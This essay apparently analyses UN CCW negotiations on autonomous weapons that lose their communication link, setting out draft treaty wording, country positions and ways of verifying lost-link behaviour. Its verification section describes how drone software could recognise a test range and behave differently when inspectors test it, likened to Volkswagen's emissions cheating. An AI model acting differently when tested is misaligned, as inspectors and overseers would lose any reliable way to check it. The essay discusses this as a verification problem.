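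Whether the rules on autonomous weapons apply to a drone out of contact could depend on how much of an attack its user must determine. Suppose an operator marks a truck and the drone strikes it two hours later. The operator has chosen the target but not the exact moment of the strike or the conditions around the truck. If the rules cover attacks in which the user doesn't determine all of these, they could cover this strike.

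Israel replied that the important judgement is the choice of target, which a person has already made. China argued that armies have used weapons set off by their targets since the First World War, and that nobody can fix the moment of those attacks in advance, so requiring a fixed moment would bring many non-autonomous weapons under the definition. Singapore pointed out that nobody can determine the actual circumstances of an attack in advance, because the weather may change or the enemy may act. It suggested that users take the anticipated circumstances into account.

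Singapore's version is the most practical. It would make an operator think before launch about what might change during the flight, without assuming that the operator can control those changes. When the chair recorded the group's understanding of the paragraph, he explained who must determine the targets but did not mention timing.

An earlier draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), went into more detail about limits on use (LAWS stands for lethal autonomous weapon systems). As it stood on 18 December 2025, governments should have:

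- limited the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks a weapon could make autonomously
- prevented the weapon from significantly changing its mission parameters without human intervention
- ensured that people could deactivate it "in a timely manner and/or" that it could destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself
- kept it within a defined perimeter and restricted it to military objects.

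The draft does not mention lost communications. The deactivation clause comes closest, but the words "and/or" weaken it a great deal, because a government could comply by giving operators only a remote off switch, which would not work if the link failed. If the clause said "and" instead, it would also require a mechanism on board. The draft sets no time limit for "timely", unlike the 30 and 120 days for land mines, and it introduces the whole list with the word "should".

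The text lost several safeguards as the group continued to revise it. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Russia and the United States were among the countries that insisted on weakening it. The adopted text no longer refers to design and development, or to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. These cuts affect weapons out of contact more than most, because a lost-link default is a design decision and a commander who has lost contact can rely only on having correctly predicted what the weapon will do.

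The definition may also be hard to apply to networks. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Sari notes that the adopted wording covers weapons and components "operating together", whereas earlier drafts required them to be functionally integrated. One sensor may find a target, another confirm it and a drone attack it, and these roles can change during a battle. He concludes that it is not always possible to determine in advance which combination counts as the weapon. A lost link would change the combination again. A drone that relies on a distant computer to recognise targets loses that ability when the link fails, while one with recognition software on board keeps it.

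### The November 2026 conference

The group's report went to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference in Geneva, which ended early on 21 November 2026. Governments gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding instrument finished by the end of 2026.

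Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a significant achievement and said a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC said the conference had missed an opportunity. Both assessments are fair. Governments have moved from discussing elements of an instrument to drafting one, but they could spend two years on a non-binding document.

Support for binding rules was broad. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 governments that wanted negotiations, 70 of them CCW members. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, put the number at around 100 in November. The ICRC said 163 governments had backed a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee in October. But the CCW decides by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block a decision. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach.

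### What each side argues

The main disagreement, for a weapon out of contact, is whether instructions given before launch can take the place of control during the attack.

The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and would restrict the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. The restriction is the ICRC's strongest argument on lost contact, because nobody has to know when the link will fail. A warship keeps its military status throughout the weapon's flight, while a bus that carried soldiers at launch may be back in civilian use before the strike. However, the restriction would not protect civilians who come close to a tank.

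The group had dropped the restriction before the ICRC wrote its August paper, and the ICRC asked the group to restore it. Even with the restriction restored, the drone sent to the crossroads could attack a requisitioned bus, because paragraph 25 excludes targets that an operator has marked.

Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of civil society groups, wants a binding treaty that requires meaningful human control. It has urged governments to start negotiating from the expert group's text (Stop Killer Robots, 2026). Its best argument about lost contact, made in its *Statement on Box V* (2026), is that people can be meaningfully responsible for a weapon only if they have meaningful control over it. Once the link fails, the operator can be blamed for what happens next but can't do anything about it. Devitt's written directives are a partial answer, because a commander can accept responsibility for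 limits set in advance, but only for situations that those limits cover.

The United States prefers the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgement". In a 2018 working paper for the expert group, it cited self-destruct, self-deactivation and self-neutralisation mechanisms as examples of how autonomy can protect civilians. This is a strong argument, because an unguided shell that nobody can recall will explode wherever it lands, whereas a drone can disarm itself. But the argument also supports requiring such mechanisms, and the United States has resisted a binding instrument that could require them.

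In 2023, the United States issued a non-binding political declaration on military AI, and Ukraine has endorsed it. Governments that endorse the declaration should have safeguards for responding to unintended behaviour, for example by disengaging or deactivating a system. A system that has lost its link can be deactivated only if somebody has already programmed it to deactivate itself.

Ukraine's weapons show its position more clearly than its diplomacy does. Its strongest argument is necessity, because if its drones had to stand down whenever they lost contact, Russia could protect targets with jammers, and Ukraine would have no assurance that Russian drones followed the same rule. The argument is weaker for a drone that searches a road alone for an hour, because it puts civilians who may be Ukrainian in more danger.

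Russia sees no convincing case for new bans or restrictions. According to an automatic United Nations transcript of a September 2026 statement, its delegate said that existing law applies in full, that human control is important, and that each government should choose what form that control takes. The best argument for this position is that a torpedo, an air defence gun and a drone need different controls, so one rule about lost contact would suit none of them. In earlier papers for the group, Russia listed limits on duration and area, and the means to deactivate a weapon, among the ways to exercise control. But if each government decides for itself, nobody else can object to a bad choice.

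China has come closest to naming weapons out of contact as a problem in themselves. Its papers of 2018 and 2022 describe the weapons it considers unacceptable by five characteristics:

- they are lethal
- no human intervenes or has control at any point in the task
- nobody can terminate them once they have started
- they attack without discrimination
- they learn by themselves and exceed what people expected of them.

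The third characteristic, that nobody can end the attack, would cover a drone that carries on after losing its link for good. But if a weapon must have all five characteristics to count as unacceptable, hardly any would. Learning is one of the five, and a drone that only follows its last instruction doesn't learn, so China could build one and still oppose unacceptable weapons. The argument would be stronger if the inability to end an attack were enough by itself to trigger a rule.

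Turkey stated the opposite view most clearly. On the last day of the expert group's work, its delegate said the text should not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use, and that one paragraph allows functions within "mission parameters previously authorized by a human being". On that reading, a lost link makes no difference as long as the weapon stays within those parameters. But the facts behind the parameters can change while the weapon is still within them. For example, the drone may still be inside its area and time limit when a school bus parks beside the truck.

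### Checking a line of software

A treaty could require every armed drone to disarm itself within ten minutes of losing contact. Inspectors could test a similar rule for mines on a sample. If 29 mines all destroyed themselves on time, the inspectors could be 95% confident that the failure rate was below about 10%. To be equally confident that it was below one in 1,000, they would need about 3,000 tests without a failure. The results would also be evidence about other mines from the same production line, unless the factory changed the design.

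If inspectors jammed 29 drones and all of them disarmed, the test would give the same statistical confidence. But like a demonstration flight, it would show only how the drones behave with the software and settings loaded that day. On an ArduPilot drone, for example, the response to lost contact is a setting that the owner can change from a laptop without altering the program.

A drone could also be programmed to behave differently when inspectors test it. In 2015, US regulators found that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and run more cleanly during them. Researchers exposed the cars by measuring their exhaust on the road. Drone software could similarly use the drone's position to recognise a test range, and disarm if jammed there but continue the attack if jammed over the front. Inspectors could not test drones under real conditions in the same way, because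 no army would let them jam its drones in battle.

A digital fingerprint could help inspectors check a drone's software without revealing the code. They would calculate a short number from the approved software and check later that the drone's software produces the same one. Changing even one character of the software would change the number. But the fingerprint would also have to cover the settings and the mission file, which crews change before every flight. Inspectors could separate the lost-link settings from the route and fingerprint only those, if they could be sure that no other part of the software overrode them. They would need their own way to read the drone's memory, since its software could be written to report the expected number even after being changed.

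Governments may resist even that much access. Turkey stated for the record that nothing in the expert group's report should require countries to share source code or training data. The CCW has no inspectors. Under Amended Protocol II, governments report on their own compliance and meet once a year to discuss it.

A physical limit would be easier to check. The warhead's fuze could run from a small sealed battery that software can't recharge, so the warhead could not explode on command after, say, two hours. Inspectors could open a few drones and measure the batteries without reading any code. This is the flat-battery backup from Amended Protocol II, and it has the same disadvantage, because the clock would start at launch and not when contact was lost. The limit would therefore stop attacks by drones that were still in full contact, while a drone that lost contact early would remain dangerous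 for almost the full two hours.

An army could still cheat by fitting bigger batteries. If each swap took ten minutes, 10,000 drones would take about 1,700 hours of work, which 50 technicians could finish in under a week. A software update might reach all of them the same day. Because changing batteries is slower, other governments would have some chance of noticing it before a war, but not during one.

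In a war, each side can examine the enemy drones it recovers, as Ukrainian and Russian investigators already do. They might find the lost-link settings in the computer's memory and publish them. But the recovered drones are a misleading sample, because those that disarmed themselves and landed as the treaty required are likely to be intact, while those that broke the rule and attacked have usually destroyed the evidence.
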